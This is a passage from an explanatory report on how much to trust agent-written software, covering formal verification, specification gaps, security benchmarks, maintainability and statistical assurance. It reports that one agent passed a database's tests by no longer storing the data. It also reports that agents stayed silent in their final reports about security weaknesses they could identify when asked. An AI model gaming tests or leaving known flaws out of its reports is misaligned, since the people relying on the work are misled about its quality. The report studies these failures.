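Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the project's libraries and found that the existing harnesses called, on average, 22.1 percent of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5 percent. They propose replacing these harnesses with a "verification harness", which interprets its input as a list of calls and tries every permitted sequence of them. An agent works out from the documentation which sequences are permitted, then builds the harness. Verification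 harnesses call 89.3 percent of the functions on average.

Nobody has yet proved the theorems that these broader harnesses would generate. They will be harder to prove because each call can depend on everything before it, so the agent has to find an invariant that holds throughout, such as that the reading position never passes the end of the file. The 22.1 percent figure may exaggerate the gap in protection, since developers tend to write fuzz harnesses for the functions that handle untrusted data. But ordinary fuzzing with the new harnesses found new bugs, so the functions that the developers' harnesses miss aren't harmless.

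### Ordinary processors and whole kernels

A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a program for x86, the processor family that most desktop computers and servers use instead of RISC-V. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic, a security company, believes this is the first published proof to cover such a program from start to exit.

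Even a very simple program is complicated on x86. When it starts, glibc compares strings using a routine optimized for speed, which has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent routine in the small C library that Anthropic and Theorem used has 14 instructions and four jumps. Zellic's proof also depends on many assumptions, including that the program runs on one particular model of processor. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code runs. The project was only about six weeks old, so it is better seen as evidence that such proofs are possible for x86 programs than as a method ready for general use.

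Agents have also verified the kernel of xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof that took 102 days and reports 1,266,274 lines of Rocq written by agents. Unlike the Anthropic and Theorem proofs, this one covers several processors running at once. A kernel proof no longer has to take a decade, although the 102 days can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years because the theorems are different.

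### The case for not reading the code

If agents can write proofs, perhaps people can stop checking programs line by line. Kleppmann made this argument in December 2025, and it has five parts:

1. Language models can write proofs, which removes most of the labour that made verification rare.
2. A wrong proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the agent tries again.
3. An accepted proof shows that the program meets its specification on every input.
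4. A specification is much easier to write than a proof.
5. A person who has checked the specification therefore doesn't need to read the code, just as programmers don't read the machine code that their compilers produce.

Others think people will have little choice. Ammann (2026), in the programme thesis for a research effort at ARIA, a British government funding agency, says that agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but the ability to verify it hasn't kept pace. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that proof might also make agents faster. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026), written after an interview with de Moura, discusses this idea and describes a case in which an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed its tests. If the agent had needed to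 prove that the database kept the data it was given, it could have tried any optimisation, and the checker would have rejected that one.

The first part of Kleppmann's argument was partly a forecast when he published it, since a specialist still had to guide the models. The 2026 results support it well. The second part is nearly right. A checker can have bugs, but it is small, the same one can check every proof, and developers can write others independently. As Lean's developers point out, disagreements between checkers expose bugs that no single checker would reveal.

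The comparison with compilers is weaker because a compiler translates a program whose behaviour somebody has already decided in detail. An agent working from a specification chooses everything the specification leaves open, and the proof doesn't constrain those choices. For example, if a clinic manager approved only the first booking rule, the agent could produce a program that refuses every booking, with a valid proof that the program follows that rule.

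The third and fourth parts need closer examination. Let $P$ be the program and $M$ a mathematical description of the machine that runs it. A proof checker establishes the first of these statements, while the second is the condition that a good specification has to meet, with $K$ standing for facts about the clinic and $R$ for what the clinic requires:

$$M, P \vdash S \qquad \text{and} \qquad K, S \vdash R$$

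If both hold, the program gives the clinic what it requires, provided that $M$ and $K$ are true and that $P$ is the program the clinic actually runs. The checker can't confirm any of those three conditions. Like the specification and the checker itself, they are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean.

### Proofs about the wrong thing

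Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and describing the program in a form that a proof assistant can handle. When an agent rewrites a program in Lean, the proof is about the Lean version, which may leave out an error in the original or assume that two things never happen at once.

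One benchmark tested how well models write formal descriptions of real systems. Researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a data store that keeps copies of its data on several computers and uses a published method called Raft to keep them consistent. Claude returned essentially the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for following the rules of the formal language but about 46 percent for matching the real code.

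Verifying the executable itself, as Anthropic, Theorem and Zellic do, largely removes this problem, because the proof concerns the same file that the processor runs. The proof also doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Rust's compiler, for example, is supposed to reject programs that misuse memory unless the programmer has marked the code as unsafe. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler accepted although it reads memory after freeing it. A proof about source code that relied on the compiler's guarantee would have been wrong for such a program.

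When a separate description is unavoidable, people can test it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents copy functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, into Lean. They compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. An agent that hadn't written the copy then had to approve the work.

The specification is harder to justify, because there may be nothing to compare it with except what somebody wants. Results conflict on whether models can write good specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark of short programming problems that require a model to write a formal specification and then a program with a proof. Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems. But Tolmach and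 Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the translations, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, models wrote specifications that accepted wrong outputs, and the models judging those specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

CLEVER's problems are small and clearly stated, so they are probably the easier case. Even there, no checker can decide whether a specification is right, so a person has to read it.

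Kleppmann accepts this, and the disagreement is about how much reading remains. Li and colleagues give one of the few measurements. Their system wrote specifications and proofs for 259 functions in seven sets of C code, and people then reviewed whether the specifications matched what the code was for. They estimate that the review took between ten minutes and eight hours for each set. In one case, a reviewer asked why a specification allowed certain functions to run only in a particular order. The restriction hid a bug that read memory out of bounds. The proof was valid because it assumed that nobody would call the functions in any other order.

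Eight hours is far less than 20 person-years, but the reviewers must be able to read formal specifications. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. More people than that can read a formal specification, but a clinic manager probably can't.

### Proofs and physical machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" that nobody can prove what a running program will do. Mathematicians can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can establish how a physical process behaves. In the notation above, a proof shows that $S$ follows from $M$ and $P$, but no proof shows that $M$ is true of the physical computer.

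Fetzer is right about this, and the assumptions in Zellic's proof illustrate it. But engineers still calculate whether a bridge will stand, though they face the same limit. The usefulness of a proof depends on how often $M$ is wrong compared with $P$. Millions of programs run on a processor design, so its faults are found quickly, while a new program may have been tested only by its builder. People can also check $M$ by experiment, as Fetzer would want. The xv6 project, for example, ran test programs through its description of the hardware and compared the results with those of a reference implementation.

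A stronger objection is that people have found bugs in verified software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues published "An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems", which examined three systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

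None of the 16 was in the part that the proofs covered. That is a strong result for the proofs, but bugs elsewhere can still crash a user's server. The same pattern has appeared in agent-written software. One example is lean-zip, a compression program written and verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a developer tested it with a fuzzer 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

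These cases suggest testing a verified program at the boundary between its proved and unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test this boundary, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Another response is to prove the whole executable correct, including the connecting code and the runtime, so that only the operating system and the hardware remain outside the proof.

Announcements of formal verification often leave unclear which parts of a system the proofs cover. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in a cryptographic system whose makers had announced a project to verify the correctness of all its core components. The proofs established strong security properties, but only for certain parts. The term "formally verified" means very little without the theorem that was proved, the code it covers, and the assumptions it depends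 on.

### When the specification is simpler than the code

The case for proof is strongest when a specification is much shorter than the program and much easier to understand. Compression is a good example. The code is intricate, but for every input $x$ it should be true that

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

A program that leaves its input unchanged satisfies this too, so the specification also has to describe the compressed format or require smaller files. Even with that addition, it is far easier to read than the program. The same is true for a program that makes timetables, because a timetable is harder to find than to check. The simplest specification is that the program doesn't crash. It is the same for every program, so Anthropic and Theorem could generate theorems for 239 harnesses without writing any by hand.

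A complicated system can also have one simple property that matters more than the others. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved for a model of its system that any transaction the system accepts will be able to pay its fees when the system carries it out. The rules that ensure this have many exceptions, but the property fits in one sentence. The proof took four weeks of a person's work in July 2025, and the company thinks agents could now do more than 95 percent of that work.

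Python is at the other extreme. It has no precise written definition, and the reference manual hardly covers unusual cases, so in practice the right behaviour is whatever CPython does. When Andrews and Zhang reported their results, their agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean and covered 16 percent of CPython. A specification like that is no easier to read than the code, and nobody could approve it as a statement of what Python ought to do without knowing Python's code almost as well as its developers do. The effort was still worthwhile because it led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

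A specification can be too long to review even when each part is simple. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could have properly reviewed harnesses that long. Business software has a similar problem, since a specification of a clinic's rules on late cancellations needs as many exceptions as the code. It may be impossible to write down what makes a screen or layout good.

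The booking program contains both kinds of specification. Its overlap rules take a few lines, a manager could approve them in plain English, and breaking them causes the problem the clinic wants to solve, so it is worth proving that the program follows them. The short proof above wouldn't be enough, though, because it covers only requests that arrive one at a time. To rule out two receptionists saving clashing bookings at the same instant, the theorem would have to cover every order in which the program and its database might carry out the steps of both requests. The clinic would still have to rely on the database behaving as documented, and on ordinary tests for the cancellation charges, the reminders and the screens.

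## Security, maintainability and other qualities that tests miss

The clinic's booking program could pass every test and still let a stranger read patients' records. Most test suites check behaviour, meaning that a given input produces the right output. They rarely cover these qualities:

- Security is a program's resistance to people who deliberately try to misuse it.
- Maintainability is how easily somebody can change the program later without breaking it.
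- Performance under load is how well the program copes with many users or a lot of data.
- Fit with conventions is how closely new code follows the habits of the project it joins, such as using the project's existing function for reading dates instead of adding another.

### Why behavioural tests miss them

Security concerns every possible input, including those an attacker chooses. Suppose one request in a billion exposes another patient's record. Ordinary patients will probably never send that request, and random tests are unlikely to include it, but an attacker who works it out needs to send it only once. Specifications also tend to list what a program should do and leave out what it must never do. A test that checks whether a patient can see their own appointment will pass even if the patient can see everybody else's by changing a number in the web address. The no-crash proofs by Anthropic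 and Theorem wouldn't rule out this kind of missing permission check either.

Maintainability concerns changes that nobody has requested yet. Suppose one version of the booking program keeps the overlap rule in a single function, while another repeats it in the code for new, moved and imported bookings. Both pass the same tests. If the clinic later wants ten minutes for cleaning between patients, a developer only has to change one function in the first version, but has to find and change every copy in the second.

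Tests often miss slow code because they use very little data. The `can_book` function compares each request with every booking the program has already accepted, so adding $n$ bookings one at a time takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. A test with 50 bookings needs 1,225 comparisons and finishes instantly. Importing ten years of records, perhaps 250,000 bookings, would need about 31 billion. At ten million comparisons a second, that is nearly an hour.

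There is little evidence on how well agents' programs handle load, partly because specifications seldom include the expected load. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) leaves attacks that exhaust a server's resources out of its main results because they often exploited limits that were not in the specification.

Conventions are hard to test because many are unwritten and known only to the maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. A program written from scratch has no conventions to follow at first, but its early code sets them for later code.

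### Programs that work but can be attacked

Some researchers check both whether a program works and whether they can attack it. *BaxBench* (2025) does this for backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle users' data. Models write 28 small backends with each of 14 sets of programming tools, for a total of 392 tasks. The researchers then run functional tests and scripted attacks, called exploits, on the results. An exploit might request a file that users aren't allowed to read, or enter a database command in a search box to see whether the database runs it.

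In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62 percent of the tasks. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports runs from October 2026 in which a model wrote all 28 backends with one set of tools and no reminder about security. Twenty-six worked, and exploits succeeded against nine of those, or 35 percent.

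A failed exploit is only weak evidence that a program is secure, although a successful one proves that it has a weakness. Von Arx and colleagues had a language model write new exploits for the same 28 backends, which marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the original exploits had. The researchers checked all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one that was unsound, so most of the extra weaknesses were probably real. The new exploits also missed 164 programs that the original ones marked insecure, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text.

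Von Arx and colleagues also created 40 new backend tasks, most of them larger than the original ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, wrote working programs for 81 percent of the original tasks and 83 percent of the new ones. But about a quarter of its working programs for the original tasks were insecure, compared with 57 percent for the new ones. A low rate of successful attacks may therefore mean only that the programs were small or the attacks were weak.

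Agents also add features to large existing programs. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark SusVibes from 186 features whose original human-written code was insecure and was later fixed. They removed each feature from its project and asked agents to write it again. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 57 percent of the features, more than any other agent, but 79 percent of that code was insecure.

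One feature was the password check in Django, a popular set of tools for building websites. The agent's version returned the right results, so it would pass a test that checks only those. But when an account had no usable password, it returned immediately instead of taking the usual time, and an attacker could use the difference to find out which usernames exist.

Endor Labs, a security company, now tests commercial agents on 200 tasks of this kind. It tells the agents to follow good security practice, and doesn't count solutions that a model remembered or looked up. It also leaves out tasks whose tests require details that an agent could hardly guess. The table combines figures from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and two later reports, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The last column gives the share of working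 solutions that failed the security tests.

| Model and tool | Reported in 2026 | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | February | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | April | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | April | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
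| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

This is rapid progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since September. Even so, more than half of the working solutions from the best agents in the table were insecure. A high score for working code doesn't imply a high score for security. In the spring, the coding tool Cursor produced working solutions for 84.9 percent of the tasks with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but only 11.2 percent were secure with Opus and 24.0 percent with GPT-5.5. Haynes (2026) adds in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that nobody can tell which solutions are secure without reading all of them.

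Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it benefits from alarming results. Its *Agent Security League* reports an uncertainty of two to three percentage points in each score, enough to change the order of the top three.

More importantly, these tasks are not typical of software. Each is a feature that a human programmer first wrote insecurely, so the original programmers would have scored zero for security. SusVibes shows that on such features the best agents in the table repeat the person's mistake more often than not, even when their code works, but it can't show that agents write less secure code than people do.

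### Whether asking for security helps

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that security matters. In *BaxBench* in 2025, a general reminder helped only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer agents, which ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. With all three, a request to follow best practice substantially raised the share of small backends that were both working and secure.

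More detailed instructions have given mixed results. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* compares three ways of prompting a model, each over three runs of 28 backends. The totals below combine the three runs.

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 73 of 84 | 51 of 84 |
| A set of security requirements | 58 of 84 | 49 of 84 |
| Hints written to match the exploits | 67 of 84 | 58 of 84 |

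Adding the security requirements raised the share of working programs that were secure from 70 to 84 percent. But fewer programs worked, so the number that were both working and secure fell slightly. Even hints written to match the exploits, which no ordinary client could supply, added only seven programs that were both working and secure.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off on SusVibes, where the standard instructions already included a reminder about security. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with a working and secure solution from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, but slightly lowered the share with a working solution, secure or not. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the share with a working and secure solution rose to 14.5 percent, but the share with a working solution fell by seven percentage points. Their agent used a 2025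 model, and newer models may be better at writing code that is both working and secure. Still, it makes sense to rerun the functional tests after asking an agent to make a program more secure.

### Agents copy the weaknesses around them

A program's existing code can affect the security of what an agent writes more than the instructions do. Sun and colleagues took real C and C++ projects, removed a piece of code where a dangerous memory error had once occurred, and asked agents to write the missing piece. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the check that prevents the error.

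GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91 percent of attempts when similar code in the project was secure, and in 42 percent when it was insecure. The other four models had gaps of at least 25 points, and the average gap across all five was 35 points. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for every model. A general security reminder narrowed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote secure code in 100 percent of attempts beside secure code and 68 percent beside insecure code.

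When the researchers asked three of the agents whether their insecure code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific weakness about 70 percent of the time. Yet their final reports seldom warned the user. GPT-6 Astra identified the weakness in 76 percent of cases when asked, but never mentioned it in its final report. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, the three agents answered in about three-quarters of cases that they were following similar code elsewhere.

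Asking an agent to review its code after it finishes therefore looks worthwhile, though a reviewer from outside the conversation would be more independent. It isn't clear how many false alarms such reviews would produce, because the researchers asked only about code they already knew was insecure.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much existing code matters in an average project, because the researchers chose places where similar code existed and edited that code to be mostly secure or mostly insecure. It also had only 20 pairs of tasks. When the surrounding code was separate backends that the agent didn't need to read, the average gap was 7.8 points. But the result matters for programs that agents build over many sessions, since agents may copy an early weakness into later code.

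### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

A maintainer who reviews a change can consider qualities that tests don't measure. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They also judged changes written by people, which let METR adjust for inconsistency in their decisions.

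The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code included poor quality, damage to other parts of the project and failure to do the main job, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for basic functional errors, not style. So a good part of the gap comes from weak tests that missed wrong behaviour a better test suite could have caught. Ordinary tests would still not have caught code that was merely hard to read.

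The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. They also got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after reading the maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, but it warns that test scores alone may make agents seem more useful than they are.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has since turned maintainers' judgement into a benchmark called FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped write its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that some of the criteria are "blockers", which cover faults that a maintainer would refuse to accept in a review. A solution passes only if it has none of these faults. Each solution also gets a score based on a weighted list of criteria, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode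 1.1* notes that this score is zero if the solution has any blocker.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest result on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4 percent (Hyrax, 2026). Hyrax concludes that maintainers would reject the other 86.6 percent of the model's changes. That follows only if 13.4 percent is the pass rate and not the weighted score, because a solution can lose points on the weighted score without having a blocker. The figure also covers only the hardest third of the tasks, and newer models would probably do better.

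FrontierCode brings maintainability closer to automatic grading, but its criteria still come from people who know a particular project well. A new program has no maintainers yet, so its owner would need someone else to decide which faults should block it.

### Agents extending their own programs

When an agent builds a program from scratch, it also decides how to organise the code. In ProgramBench, where agents recreate existing programs, Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put all their code in a single file, while the human-written originals were usually split into many. A single file makes it harder for several agents to work in parallel without overwriting one another's changes, though the code inside it can still be clearly divided. Agents in ProgramBench also had no reason to prepare for later changes, because the hidden tests measured only behaviour and nobody asked for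 another version.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the specification grows and the agent has to extend its own earlier code. The agent chooses how to organise the code, so a bad early decision can make later checkpoints harder. In March 2026, none of 15 agents completed a whole problem, and the best passed 14.8 percent of the checkpoints.

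Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. By their measures, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. Erosion here means that complexity builds up in a few functions that are already complicated. The human projects also deteriorated less often over their histories, and by less. The comparison isn't quite fair, because open-source projects often have reviewers who reject messy changes and contributors who tidy up old code, while the agents were working through a series of requests for new features. An agent told to reorganise its code between features might do better.

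More recent agents have done much better on precisely specified work. Claude Opus 5.5 completed about half of the growing features in *FEATUREARC*. But in Carlini's C compiler, a much larger project, new changes kept breaking code that had worked.

Together, these results suggest that agents can extend their own code for a few rounds, but not reliably. They don't show how much of the trouble comes from badly organised code. Later stages may simply be harder, and an agent that misunderstood the specification would fail even in a well-organised program. A direct experiment would have the same agent add the same feature to two programs that behave identically, one tidy and one messy. Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment for security and found that the surrounding code made a large difference.

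### Code that people never have to change

Maintainability may matter only because people read slowly. An agent can read thousands of lines in seconds and doesn't get bored by repetition. If the code becomes unmanageable, an agent might reorganise it or rebuild the whole program from the specification. If agents do all the later work, it may not matter that a human maintainer would dislike the code.

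This is a good objection to some of the standards maintainers apply. A rule about naming variables may help people more than it helps agents, and a project with no human developers could reasonably drop it. Agents also make old mistakes easier to correct. A team that would never have taken a month to reorganise working code might let an agent try it overnight, if the tests are good enough to show whether anything broke.

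But many maintainability problems affect agents too. If the code contains three copies of the overlap rule and an agent changes only two, it creates a bug. Repetitive code uses up an agent's limited context window. Agents also copy patterns from existing code, including ones they can recognise as insecure when asked.

Rebuilding the program avoids the old structure but loses any rule missing from the specification. The new program must also read all the data the old one saved. Rebuilding is most attractive for small programs with complete specifications, which are also the easiest to maintain.

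The useful standard for maintainability is whether the next agent can change the program safely. A client can partly test this before accepting the program. For example, a clinic could give a fresh agent the finished code for its booking program and ask it to add ten minutes for cleaning between patients. The clinic could then check that the new rule applies to new, moved and imported bookings, and rerun the old tests. This could reveal that the rule against overlapping bookings is scattered through the code, which the original tests could not detect. However, the clinic can try only a few of the changes it may eventually need.

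## How much evidence justifies how much trust

After the tests, reviews and trial changes, the clinic has to decide whether to let patients depend on the program. This requires assurance, which is justified confidence in a stated claim about a program in a stated use. The claim must be specific enough to support with evidence, such as "On an ordinary working day at this clinic, the chance that the program accepts two clashing bookings is below 1 in 10,000", rather than "The booking program works". Because that claim covers only this clinic, a hospital with forty rooms would need its own evidence, even for the same code.

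We can give software a probability of failure even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program is either correct or incorrect relative to its specification. But its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its faults show up unpredictably too, and the program has a failure rate in use.

### What a clean record shows

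Suppose a program fails on a randomly chosen run with probability $p$. If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ random runs all succeed, the failure probability is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. If it were higher, $n$ successes in a row would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

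After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a clinic that handles 300 booking requests a day could still have a failure every three or four days.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar result by calculating what an observer with no earlier opinion should believe. For this observer, after $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A thousand hours without a failure give an even chance of lasting another thousand, and about a 9 percent chance of lasting another ten thousand.

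Some systems need to be far more reliable. The usual requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this isn't excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting a claim that a system meets the requirement would take about three billion failure-free hours. Running day and night, one copy of the program would need 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 copies would need 34 years.

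### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that nobody could use statistical testing to establish failure rates as low as one in a billion per ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies of such a system on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

They also considered a less direct method, in which engineers repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. Using data from six programs in an earlier experiment, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take tens of thousands of years at best, even if the trend continued perfectly.

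Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion using test data from a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and repairing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini argued that better statistics couldn't solve the problem because there isn't enough evidence.

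Today's much faster computers help with only some programs. Butler and Finelli described one exception, a system that receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing would be enough for their one-in-a-billion target. The exception doesn't cover flight control, which receives ten or more inputs every second.

The clinic's program is much closer to the exception. If a computer can process 1,000 booking requests a second, it can simulate a day of 300 requests in under a second and 30,000 days in two and a half hours. If all of those days passed without a failure, then by the $3/n$ rule the chance of a failure on any working day would be below 1 in 10,000, or about one bad day in 40 years. The clinic can easily run that many simulations, but it is harder to be sure that the rule applies to them.

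### The premises behind the number

The rule assumes that the runs resemble real use, that somebody recognises every failure, and that the program doesn't change.

Tests that resemble real use imperfectly can still bound the failure rate in use. If no situation is more than $c$ times as common in real use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the rate in the tests. A simulator that produces emergency appointments a tenth as often as they really occur could weaken the clinic's bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it never produces the day when the clocks change, the clean runs provide no evidence about that day.

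More random test runs don't show whether a program can withstand attackers, because attackers choose their inputs. The relevant evidence is that capable people or agents have searched for a damaging request and failed to find one. If twenty skilled testers each spend a week trying to break in and none succeeds, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about one in seven similar testers would succeed. This evidence gets weaker with time because attackers with newer models aren't similar to those testers.

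Mistakes in judging the results have a simpler effect. If the checks notice only a fraction $d$ of failures, the bound rises from $3/n$ to

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If the checks detect only half of the failures, the bound doubles. If the tests are based on the same misunderstanding as the program, $d$, the fraction of failures detected, may be zero for the failures that matter most. A clinic that relies on complaints has the same problem because a patient whose record has leaked may never find out.

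### When an agent rewrites the program every day

Suppose an agent improves the booking program every night. After a year, the clinic has used 250 versions, each with a record of 300 clean requests. The latest version's record supports a bound of only 1 in 100 on its failure rate, though the clinic might mistakenly count all 75,000 clean requests as evidence for it.

Littlewood and Strigini make the point about repairs. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so after a fix, nobody can be confident that the program is even as reliable as before unless they have evidence that the fix introduced no new fault. How much of the old evidence carries over therefore depends on what is known about the change:

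$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + r$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the new version fails on a request that the old one would have handled correctly. The old version's record bounds only $p_{\text{old}}$, so the clinic needs separate evidence about $r$, which it can get in several ways.

It can replay recent requests through both versions. If 30,000 representative requests produce the same answers, $r$ is below about 1 in 10,000. Because either bound could be wrong, we can be only about 90 percent confident that both hold. Replaying doesn't help with a new feature, since the old version has no answers to compare against.

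The clinic can also limit which parts of the program the agent may change. If the agent may edit only the screens, and the code that checks for clashes runs separately with its own permissions, most of the earlier evidence about clashes still applies. Automated tests and proofs have an advantage over evidence from operation, because a computer can rerun them for every version, given enough processing time, while a year of operation takes another year to repeat.

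The agent's past changes provide weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a development method will succeed again after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, starting from no opinion:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If an agent has made 98 changes, all harmless, the formula gives a 99 percent chance that the next one will be harmless too. But on the same assumptions, the chance that the next hundred are all harmless is only about even, and an agent making ten changes a day would make that many in two weeks. The formula also assumes that the new work resembles the old, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. If the agent's developer replaces the model behind it, the clinic is arguably relying on a different builder.

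Making small changes to a trusted design is still good practice, but it doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. Carlini's C compiler seems to have reached a similar point in its late stages.

### Writing down the argument

Since no single kind of evidence is enough for a demanding claim, engineers combine several in an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim and states its assumptions. For the claim that the clinic won't send two patients to one room, it might have five steps:

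- The specification covers every way of making or moving a booking. The manager has read and approved it.
- The program meets the specification when requests arrive one at a time. There is a proof.
- Simultaneous requests don't cause clashes. The evidence is the database's documentation and a test under heavy load.
- The clinic runs the exact version that the proof covers. A technician has compared the files.
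- Staff follow the schedule. Somebody watched them for a week.

The claim depends on all five, so the doubts add up. If $d_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is false, then

$$P(\text{all steps hold}) \ge 1 - \sum_i d_i$$

With a 5 percent doubt about each step, confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 75 percent. Writing the steps down also shows where more work would help. A second proof would help this clinic very little if the biggest doubt is whether staff follow the schedule.

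When several kinds of evidence support the same step, how much they add depends on how correlated their errors are. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that came from a company with a good record and then passed a long test. They thought an observer should be more confident than with either piece of evidence alone, but not dramatically so. In one of their examples, an observer can believe after a thousand-hour test that a program will typically run for a million hours before failing only if they more or less believed it before the test.

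An assurance case can also persuade people of something false. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been worthless as a safeguard, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. An agent could write a fluent case for almost any program, so an independent reviewer should look for the weakest step in it.

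### Depending less on the program

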